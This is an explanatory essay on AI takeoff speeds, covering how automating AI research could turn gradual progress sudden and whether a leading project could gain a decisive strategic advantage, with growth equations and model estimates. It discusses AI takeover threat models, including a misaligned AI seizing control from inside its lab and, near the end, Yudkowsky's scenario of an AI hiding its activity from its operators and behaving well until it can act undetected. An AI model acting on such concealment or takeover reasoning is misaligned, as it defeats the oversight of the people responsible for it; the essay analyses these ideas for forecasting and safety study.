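# Gradual then sudden AI progress, and whether a late chance for decisive action reopens

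## What the question is and where it came from

In discussions of the future of artificial intelligence, *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers have disagreed since at least 2008 about how long takeoff will last and whether one company or government will end up controlling everyone else. In the older picture, a single project builds a single AI, which then improves itself so fast that nobody can catch up. Many people now expect a more gradual course, in which AI improves over a number of years, many firms and states have it, and the most advanced developer (the *leader*) stays only a little ahead of the next one (the *follower*). In that case, no one ever seems to be far enough ahead to settle the outcome alone.

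Gradual progress could still speed up sharply once AI systems do most of the research that goes into better AI systems. A lead of a few months could then mean a large lead in capability, and a chance for decisive action that gradual progress appeared to rule out might come back late. The question is whether it would, how long it would last, and what an actor would need in order to use it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, recorded the first half of this puzzle as an argument other people had made to him (Kokotajlo 2019). They argued that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were unrealistic to imagine one project winning by itself, because sudden jumps in technology are very rare and one project can hardly out-invent the rest of the world combined. They thought the Industrial Revolution was a better model, with continuous growth spread over many factions.

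The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar case against Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson never denied that an economy run on AI would grow faster than today's. He thought the issue was how fast one AI system would grow relative to the entire rest of the world at the time (according to *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on the researcher Issa Rice's Issawiki), and that is still the issue.

### The terms

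Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary. As *Redefining Fast Takeoff* explains, Bostrom measures the speed of takeoff by how much real time passes between human-level AI and *superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field. For him, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes, hours or days.

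The timing in this question depends on what AI can do, and the economy may lag well behind. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, treat the speed of capability gain and the speed of economic transformation as separate disputes. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to put the machines to work.

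*Decisive strategic advantage* is Bostrom's term too. It means a lead in technology and other advantages large enough to allow "complete world domination". Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that an actor with this lead might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail. Whether a lead is decisive also depends on the world its holder faces. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

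One possible historical example is the American monopoly on atomic weapons just after 1945. Readers argued over it in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by Grace (2014). One thought the United States could have gone on to dominate the world if it had struck Soviet cities with its first few bombs and built more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing a very large territory, much of its army and most of its factories, and in 1945 still had a good air force and air defenses. Grace added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that world domination would have been much harder for a small group within the country. The disagreement was mostly about how much the other side had left, a question that will come up again with AI.

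In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Bostrom that there were good reasons to expect a decisive advantage from a *very fast* change in capability, especially one that surprised most of the world. Without such a change, Christiano saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

A *pivotal act* is one action by one actor that ends the period of acute danger from AI. The idea is Yudkowsky's. According to its entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, researchers once applied "pivotal" to catastrophes as well, but by late 2021 they used it only for events that secure a good outcome or make one far more likely. In one of the entry's examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at ten thousand times normal speed. The copies might still fail to work out how to make AI safe, but they could do centuries of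 work while everyone else was rushing. An AI that can only prove chosen mathematical theorems does not qualify, however much it helps mathematics, because the race to build stronger AI would go on as before.

A pivotal act does not require world domination, since an actor could in principle end the danger and then leave everybody alone. But Yudkowsky's toy example is an AI that destroys all the other AI chips in the world, and anyone able to do that against resistance is probably close to having a decisive strategic advantage.

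Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, wanted the same result without a lone actor. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* defines a *pivotal process* as a set of steps by many actors that together end the danger. Critch's example is a worldwide defense against dangerous AI using devices that disable electronics with electromagnetic pulses. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed the whole system on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each did a part, such as designing the devices or installing them in their own jurisdictions. Critch concedes that the coordination would be very hard, but still thinks it safer than having a single laboratory plan to act for everyone, because such a plan would frighten other laboratories into trying to act first.

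### Christiano's four-year test

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version that already transforms the world. To make the claim checkable, he proposed counting takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

At 3 percent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. So even the "slow" case includes several years of growth at six times the ordinary rate, followed by much faster growth. Christiano thought the whole process could take only a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. Christiano also added a companion condition, an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. AI Impacts, a research group,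 generalized the idea to test it on historical data, asking whether, whenever output doubled in *n* years, it had already completed a doubling in 4*n* years or fewer.

In the chat published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky said he mainly expected output to grow about 5 percent a year until, quite suddenly, a superintelligence kills everyone. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling of output would come before the first one-year doubling, if taking apart the solar system counts as a one-year doubling.

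The test covers only what happens before the first one-year doubling of output begins. Imagine two worlds in which output doubles over four years and then doubles again in one. In the first, the next doubling takes a month and the one after that takes a day. In the second, output keeps doubling once a year for a decade. Both worlds pass the test and count as slow, although the final doublings in the first happen too fast for a parliament to meet about them. Christiano meant the test to leave out what comes later. He thought the main disagreement was about what the world would be like when superintelligence arrived, and whether weaker AI would already have changed it beyond recognition.

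*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises a second problem: AI can develop gradually and still count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. Suppose that AI accounts for 1 percent of world output and quadruples every year, while everything else grows at 3 percent. Starting from 100, world output in successive years is 106, 121, 172 and 367. It more than doubles in the last of those years, and no four-year interval before that had doubled it. The test therefore classifies this as a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew smoothly throughout. Total output jumps because AI grows from a small share of it to a large one. This makes the test a poor guide to how smoothly the technology is improving, though it remains a reasonable guide to how strange the world will look beforehand.

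### Shape before the threshold, speed after it

Christiano has said that an intelligence explosion, a runaway in which AI improves AI, seems very likely to him, though the "slow" label has led people to suppose that he expects none. Issawiki preserves the remark, in which he adds that his post was about something else. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, reports that Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance.

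Alexander later illustrated the confusion with Mount Everest. Its face is gradual and continuous, he wrote in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, since every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimeter away, but you still would not want to ski down it. He was discussing the researcher Tom Davidson's model of what people had been calling a "slow" takeoff. Davidson estimated that AI would need about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

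Rice drew the distinction most plainly in an informal note, Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*. ("Soft" and "hard" are older words for slow and fast, and Rice thought the name "pretty horrible".) In Rice's scenario, progress is gradual until AI has general intelligence somewhat below the human level, and the classic fast takeoff follows after it crosses some threshold. Rice suggested that people separately discuss the shape of events before the threshold and the speed of events after it, instead of arguing about soft versus hard.

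Here the *threshold* is the point at which AI does most AI research. The *gradual phase* is the years before it, when AI improves steadily and spreads. The *late speed-up* is the sharp rise in the pace of progress that some people expect after it. Two questions with two answers each give four combinations, and we can put names to most of them using Rice's comparison page.

| | Sharp speed-up after the threshold | Mild speed-up or none |
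|---|---|---|
| AI changes the world before the threshold | Rice's "soft-hard" case: Christiano, Kokotajlo | Hanson and Eric Drexler, both with a question mark |
| Little changes before the threshold | Yudkowsky | Nobody on Rice's page |

The question marks are Rice's. Hanson expected an AI economy to grow faster than today's, so his view is hard to distinguish from Christiano's. Drexler, a technology theorist, expects many specialized AI services that improve one another, with no single system that improves itself.

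Christiano and Kokotajlo are both in the top left cell because they expect AI progress to be gradual at first and explosive later. Yet Rice records opposite answers from them on whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. (Kokotajlo has since found an error in his own argument.) Their disagreement must come from something other than the shape and speed of progress.

Christiano had listed the practical consequences of a slow takeoff, and Rice considered which of them would still hold if a fast one came at the end. Rice thought it would still become obvious beforehand that AI was going to transform the world, and policymakers would still have time to respond. Time to experiment with safety methods was less certain, because methods that worked on narrow AI might fail on general AI. Christiano had also claimed that a group which restricted its AI for safety could take no pivotal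 action, because others would have AI nearly as good. Rice answered that this was "not necessarily true", since general AI could be much better than its narrow predecessors, but mostly asserted this rather than arguing for it. A follower has roughly the AI that the leader had some months earlier, so whether the leader could take such an action depends on how much AI changes in those months.

### The window

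The *window* is the time during which the leader's margin over everyone else is large enough for decisive action. A little notation helps. Let A(t) be the leader's AI capability at time t, and suppose that the follower travels the same path with a *lag* of L months, so that its capability is A(t − L). If decisive action requires a margin of D, the window is open whenever

A(t) − A(t − L) > D.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that progress runs at one unit a month, the follower is three months behind the leader, and decisive action requires a margin of more than ten units. The leader's margin stays at three, so there is no window for decisive action. Then AI takes over AI research, and the leader's pace jumps to ten units a month for six months before dropping back to one. The margin passes ten after about three weeks and reaches thirty at three months, when the follower begins its own burst.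 It stays at thirty until the leader's burst ends, then falls back to ten a little over two months later. The window is open for a bit more than seven months in total. It would never have opened if the lag were one month, because the margin would have peaked at exactly ten, or if decisive action required a margin of forty.

The window therefore depends on the size of the speed-up, the lag, and the strength of everyone else. A larger speed-up makes A rise more steeply. The lag is fixed in the example, but in practice it shrinks with *diffusion*, the spread of AI systems and know-how from the leader to others by sale, publication, copying or theft. The strength of everyone else is part of D, the hardest quantity to estimate.

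An example from the 2014 discussion gives some idea of D's size. One figure under debate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano pointed out that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Others objected that a team could beat the rest of the world without outproducing it. D also depends on when the speed-up comes. Rice supposed that even Christiano would expect a sudden winner if someone introduced a self-improving AI into a world that had nothing like it. But a real leader would face a world that had armed itself with AI during the gradual phase, and Drexler expects some of that earlier AI to be potentially decisive in capable human hands.

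The main views follow from different estimates of these quantities. Some people expect so large a speed-up that even a small lead becomes insurmountable, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the dominance doctrine. Yudkowsky's view is close to this, since he denies that slightly weaker AI would give rivals nearly as much power. Others, including Christiano, also expect the speed-up but think rivals will be too close and too strong for a small lead to be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that very advanced AI might be decisive against today's AI but not against AI that is only slightly behind it. Still others think the speed-up will be too mild to matter. In simulations in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), a superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary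 one when the remaining tasks were easy. It was 7.5 times as fast on a hard task, mainly because the ordinary agent had slowed down. Others expect dominance to come without any decisive act, as one country's or company's economy outgrows all the rest over a period of years.

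## How automating AI research could make gradual progress sudden

AI improves partly because companies buy more computer chips and partly because researchers find better software. Software here means everything apart from the hardware, including training methods and data. People used to do all of that research. As AI systems take it over, each software improvement also adds to the supply of researchers, so the next one comes sooner.

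Automation could greatly increase the supply of AI research labor. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of AI research tests, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, but even 2 million is far more than the thousands of people who do this work at the leading companies.

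The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models, but at first it might cost far more. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this point in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought. If an early system had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

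AI can also design better chips or build more of them, but those feedback loops are slower. According to Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), training a new leading model takes about three months, while new chip technology takes many months to reach data centers in quantity and a new chip factory takes years to build. Most of the debate is therefore about a *software intelligence explosion*, a speed-up from AI improving AI software alone, with a roughly fixed stock of chips.

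A feedback loop does not have to produce an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that most technologies arguably have feedback effects, and that AI has had them for a long time. Better chips have long run the tools engineers use to design the next chips. The harder question is whether the loop can keep speeding up without more people or chips.

### Why the loop is weak at first

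AI research consists of many tasks, and as long as some of them need people, those people limit the pace. Suppose researchers at a laboratory spend half their time writing code and half choosing experiments, and AI takes over the coding. They can then spend all their time choosing experiments, so the laboratory does twice as much research. After that, the research would not speed up any further, however fast the AI wrote code.

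*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a formula for this effect. The table applies it to a laboratory whose AI systems supply 1,000 times as much labor as its people. In the middle column, the laboratory needs all tasks in fixed proportions, as in the coding example. In the right-hand column, extra work on one task can partly make up for a shortage of another, using Tadepalli's assumed elasticity of substitution of 0.61.

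| Share of research tasks AI can do | Research output, fixed proportions | Research output, some substitution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 210 |
| 99% | 100 | 960 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If better software then doubles the AI labor, research output in the right-hand column rises by less than 1 percent with half the tasks automated, because people are still the limit. It rises by about 20 percent with 90 percent automated, and nearly doubles with 99 percent automated. The basic reason to think gradual progress could turn sudden is that this loop can run for years without speeding up research very much, and then become strong as the last few tasks are automated.

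### When growth speeds up

Even with no people doing the research, progress could slow down, because the easiest improvements come first. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AI systems that write papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and after two papers software efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce doubles each time. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Progress stays at the same speed if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

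The mathematical version starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe the growth of ideas. Applied to AI software, it is

dS/dt = δ · W^λ · S^(1−β).

S is software efficiency, the amount of work AI does with a given amount of computing power, and W is the amount of research labor. The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures how well research can run in parallel. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. When λ is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

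Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate:

g = δ · W^λ · S^(−β).

If the workforce is a fixed number of people, g falls as S rises, so growth slows. But if AI does all the research, the workforce is the available computing power, C, times the efficiency with which AI uses it. Substituting W = C · S gives

g = δ · C^λ · S^(λ−β).

With C fixed, growth now speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research effort*, r, so growth speeds up if r is above 1.

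Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If that effort grows by 10 percent a year and efficiency by 15 percent, r is about 1.5. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives human population as a historical example of r above 1, since a larger population had more people inventing better ways to farm. The population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

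Suppose, for example, that parallel work carries no penalty, so λ = 1 and β = 1/r. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−1/r), so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the last. At r = 1.5, this factor is about 0.79. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next three take 24, 19 and 15 days, and the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into five months. But software cannot become infinitely efficient. As it approaches physical limits, r must fall below 1, and progress then slows.

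At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before, so five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. This is a "fizzle", but efficiency still grows about 30-fold in under a year. Eth and Davidson think that is roughly as fast as the best systems improve today, when hardware and spending are growing too. Growth is this fast despite the slowdown because they start from a doubling time of one month, whereas they put the 2025 doubling time at about six months. The arrival of a huge AI workforce speeds up progress immediately, and r determines whether progress then accelerates or slows.

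The letter r has another meaning in Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Ord writes the equation as dS/dt = k · S^r, so that r is the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. In the example above, Ord's r would be 1.33 where the ratio λ/β is 1.5, and 0.57 where the ratio is 0.7. Both versions equal 1 when λ = β, so they agree about whether growth speeds up, but a value of one cannot be read as a value of the other. (Ord also argues that a real explosion depends on how quickly the time for each trip around the loop shrinks, which this equation ignores.)

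### How large is r?

The most direct estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They used the number of published papers to measure research effort in three fields, and compared its growth with the growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) included values well below 1.

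Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge. Language models use important ideas from computer vision, for example, and a count of language papers misses the work behind them. So they also made an estimate from OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power. Their figures imply that research inputs grew at a rate of about 1.15 a year while efficiency grew at 1.1, which puts r just below 1. This method leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so the true r could be higher. But both methods use data from years when computing power was growing quickly, and a simple correction for a fixed supply cuts all their estimates to a third of their original values, which puts them below 1.

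Davidson and Thomas Houlden reached a median of 1.2 by a longer route in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started from Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, which measures how cheaply researchers can train a system to a given standard. Then they made five adjustments:

- They doubled it to 2.8, because cheaper training also lets a company train a more capable model, and a smarter researcher is worth more than an extra copy.
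- They raised it to 4 for improvements that developers make after the main training run.
- They lowered it to 3 because the computing power for experiments would stop growing.
- They lowered it to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger machines to invent new methods for.
- They lowered it to 1.2 because many of the easier ideas would be gone by 2030.

Each of these adjustments is much larger than the gap between 1 and Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of 1.2 for r. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, and I think r could easily be on either side of 1.

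The equation also treats a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of AIs, which is doubtful. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Tadepalli similarly objects that the standard model implies enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

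Tadepalli therefore gives efficiency and capability separate returns. Capability determines how many tasks AI can perform, and efficiency determines how much research it does on them. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, a fixed amount of computing power is spread over a growing number of automated tasks. Without better capability, the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research, as in the table.

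Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both have wide ranges that include values below 1, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of simulations. Most of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs comes from efficiency. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, and in 85 percent of the fifth where it improved fastest.

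Davidson and colleagues also put the chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 percent. They raise it to 75 percent if AI also improves chip designs, and to 90 percent if AI and robots also build the chips, though those loops are slower. Their agreement with Tadepalli on software is weaker evidence than it appears, because nearly all the researchers cited here rely on the same few measurements of past efficiency, many of them Epoch's. About 50 percent seems a fair estimate for software alone, given those measurements.

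### How much faster progress could become

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) was an early attempt to turn these ideas into a forecast. Its model produced the estimate, mentioned earlier, of how long AI would need to go from 20 percent of human work to all of it. Davidson's best guess was that this would take 10,000 times as much *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Davidson then simulated how fast companies would get there by spending more, buying better chips and improving their software.

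The best-guess simulation took about 12 years with human effort alone and about five when AI helped with the research. Allowing for uncertainty in all the inputs brought the median down to about three years, with an 80 percent range from ten months to more than 12 years. The model is more than three years old, and its inputs are dated. It also mostly covered the years before AI could do everything, while later work covers what happens afterward in more detail.

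Davidson and Houlden's model begins when AI can do all AI research. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its computing power stays fixed. The result depends mostly on three guesses. The first is that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. The second is the range for r given above. The third is that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before hitting a ceiling, an estimate they admit involves a fair amount of guesswork.

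In about 60 percent of their simulations, at least three years of AI progress happened in one year, and in about 20 percent, at least ten years did. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including gains from extra computing power. It took about three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and about three more to reach o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

Most of the speed in a typical simulation comes from the initial jump. At the median values, each doubling of software takes about 97 percent as long as the one before, so progress hardly accelerates further. But a year at eight times the old pace would still produce eight years of software progress. That equals four years of overall progress, since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software. So even if r were slightly below 1, the year could still bring several years of overall progress.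 A high r matters more for the extreme cases, where ten years of progress happen in one.

The size of the jump is hard to check. Davidson and Houlden drew partly on a survey in which five AI researchers guessed how much an AI workforce of this kind would speed up overall progress. The answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. An economic model, another of their sources, gave 15 times for software. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because earlier AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

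Chan and colleagues leave out the initial jump and rely on r alone. Using averages from Ho and Whitfill (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), they find that each doubling of software efficiency would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

This calculation depends on an unusual value of λ, above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Economists usually assume that extra researchers get in one another's way. The choice of λ matters because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, while r depends only on their ratio. If λ were 0.6, as Davidson and Houlden assume, a tenfold speed-up would take about three years at the same r, which is still fast but would give everyone else twice as long to react.

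### How sudden would the change be?

People who expect a smooth takeoff often argue that nothing special happens when AI goes from doing 99 percent of AI research to doing all of it, because a researcher who already hands nearly everything to AI will hardly notice the last step. They also point out that AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it, and this has not yet caused an intelligence explosion.

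The table above partly supports this objection. If tasks can substitute for one another to the degree that Tadepalli assumes, automating the last 1 percent of tasks adds only about 4 percent to research output. Going from 50 to 90 percent automation multiplies output by about 35, and going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by another four or five. But if the laboratory needs tasks in fixed proportions, automating the last 1 percent multiplies output by ten.

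In either case, growth can explode without AI reaching a particular threshold. In Tadepalli's model, AI never does quite all of the research, but growth can still run away if the share left to people shrinks fast enough. So the important question is how long AI takes to go from doing, say, 80 percent of the research to doing 99 percent. If it takes ten years, the speed-up will look like more gradual progress, but if it takes six months, it will feel sudden to anyone outside the laboratory and probably to many people inside it.

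Forethought suggests that the transition begins when adding 1 percent to the AI workforce speeds up progress a tenth as much as adding 1 percent to the human workforce, and ends when it speeds up progress nine-tenths as much. In the right-hand column of the table, the transition runs from roughly 78 to 93 percent automation. Forethought thinks it could take anywhere from months to decades, but expects it to be quickest for software, because software research is entirely virtual and less varied than chip-making, and the companies that want to automate it already employ the experts whose work they need to copy.

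Some evidence suggests that AI could take over the remaining tasks quickly. Tadepalli uses data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI, on the length of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time. That length has doubled every four to seven months. If the lengths of research tasks follow a common statistical pattern (a Pareto distribution), each doubling removes the same fraction of the tasks that are still too long for AI. The high estimate for capability is based on this reasoning. But the longest tasks may not be the hardest ones for AI. Being able to work for longer would not necessarily help an AI that still had bad judgment about which research directions were worth pursuing. Chan and colleagues say that we lack data on which tasks will stay difficult and how much they will hold back progress.

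A gradual transition might also use up the gains before the fast period begins. If AI has already made research ten times faster by the time it can do all of the research, reaching 30 times the original speed only triples the pace, and researchers will have already used many of the easy ideas. Davidson and Houlden tested this with a "gradual boost" version of their model, in which AI adds 10 percent to the pace of software progress at first and its contribution grows over five years. Three or more years of progress still fit into one year in 59 percent of simulations, and ten or more years in 32 percent.

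On Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, years of gradual acceleration need not prevent a very fast year. The second figure is higher than in the main model, but this does not show that gradual automation makes the burst bigger, because they also gave the gradual version a higher median r (1.7) and more room for improvement. They did so because it starts earlier, when software has further to go.

"Sudden" progress in these models still takes months or years, and Davidson and Houlden place a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense well outside the range they consider likely. They doubt that even 30 years of progress could fit into one year without a major new approach to AI. Training time is one reason for caution, since a company that needs three months to train each new model cannot complete the whole feedback loop in a week. It could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs, or improve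 existing models without retraining them from scratch. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version of their model in which training runs get shorter as progress speeds up, which uses up some of the software gains. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed.

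## The view that a late window opens for the leader

People who expect a late window give two main reasons. The first is that even a short lead is worth a lot when progress is very fast. The second is that some abilities bring almost no power until they are complete, and then bring a great deal. Kokotajlo made the best-known argument for the first, and Yudkowsky for the second.

### A short lead in fast times

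Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He still thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world. He worried that an AI with bad goals might take over from inside the leading project, and did not expect a human group to do so. He thought a project that did control its AI might hold back from taking over, and perhaps help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized projects.

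Kokotajlo's argument begins with military history. He borrowed the Elo ratings used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means winning about 90 percent of the time, and guessed that Germany in 1939 had an advantage of that size over the entire world of 1910. He also claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a pilot in a dogfight against planes 30 years older would be limited only by ammunition. He concluded that any state that pulled 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over. However, several states stayed close to the lead and kept one another in check.

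Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and these are guesses. They are also mostly about winning battles, which is easier than occupying a world of well over a billion people.

If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years of it takes anywhere from a little under four months to three years. Kokotajlo thought leads of that length were common. The Soviet Union, for example, had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

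The last premise is that the leader can stay ahead for a few years by keeping secrets. Everyone can use published ideas, but only the leader can also use its own unpublished ones. It therefore has more to build on than any single rival, even if the rest of the world combined discovers far more. Kokotajlo made this argument in reply to people who said that no project could out-invent everyone else. He also expected research to speed up much more than spying, because people and institutions would still be much the same. Secrecy would be easier for an AI company than it was for England, which tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country. One company leaks less than a whole economy, and England would have had to keep its secrets for decades rather than a few years. The leader also would not have to sell its best technology to survive, since investors and parent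 companies already paid for years of losses at AI companies.

In Kokotajlo's illustration, the leading companies "go quiet" early on. The leader starts a year ahead, but spying, sales and leaks cut this to six months. Kokotajlo equates those six months with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. The lead would be equivalent to at least 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

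### Kokotajlo's mistake

Kokotajlo later reviewed the argument and found a more serious problem. He had confused two measures of a lead, the number of secret ideas the leader has and the time the follower would need to catch up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader has 30 ideas the follower lacks and the follower discovers ten ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. Then many published discoveries make everyone ten times as fast. The follower now discovers 100 ideas a year and can catch up in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff like this would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

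How far the leader pulls ahead depends on where the acceleration comes from. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. If each project relies entirely on its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart. If 90 percent of the acceleration comes from published research, which acts like a strong wind behind both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

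A reader asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas, in which case the shrinking gap in time would not matter. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and admitted that his model was "a bit janky". But even if power does depend on the lead in ideas, the original argument would still fail, because the leader in the example still has only 30 secret ideas after the speed-up. If 30 were not enough for world domination before, they are probably not enough now.

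Kokotajlo's improved version keeps the claims that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive and that leads of this length are common. It also lists things that could lengthen a lead. For example, a company known to be ahead attracts talent and investment, and can lobby for rules that keep competitors out. He had come to think these effects would have to be very strong to offset the automatic shrinkage of leads.

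He did not give up the conclusion entirely. He thought that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a single company. He also pointed out that small groups often gain control of large ones, and imagined a company taking over the United States government through lobbying and activism aided by its technology, rather than through war. By then, though, he had become less interested in decisive strategic advantage than in points of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome.

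Automated AI research supports Kokotajlo's argument better than the Industrial Revolution does. If a laboratory's own AI systems do most of its research on its own chips, most of the acceleration comes from inside the laboratory rather than from progress its rivals share. The leader then stays the same number of months ahead while its lead in capability grows, as long as its discoveries don't reach its rivals.

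### Yudkowsky's thresholds

Christiano argued that if AI could give someone a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have spent less money a little earlier and gained a large military advantage from a slightly worse AI. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the impact (Yudkowsky and Christiano). In his scenario, the AI that takes over is the one that has improved itself and invented nanotechnology, and the AI from six months earlier does not have 95 percent of that nanotechnology.

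He gave several reasons. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may be much less than 95 percent as intelligent as one with all 20. Some abilities are useful only when nearly perfect. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to wait until it could hide everything, because they would catch it if it acted sooner. Its operators might see only good behavior until then. People could have a similar reason to wait, since showing off an AI that was almost powerful enough would attract attention without deciding the outcome.

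Yudkowsky also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in design can make an enormous difference to the result. The outcome depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. If the average is 0.999, the chain reaction dies out, but if it is 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 rounds, which take only minutes.

Yudkowsky is right that the two sides of the threshold differ in kind, but the speed of the change also depends on how long each round of AI improvement takes. If each round required a new three-month training run, a factor of 1.001 would double the pace of progress in about 173 years. For the change to be sudden, the factor must rise well above 1 or the rounds must be very short.

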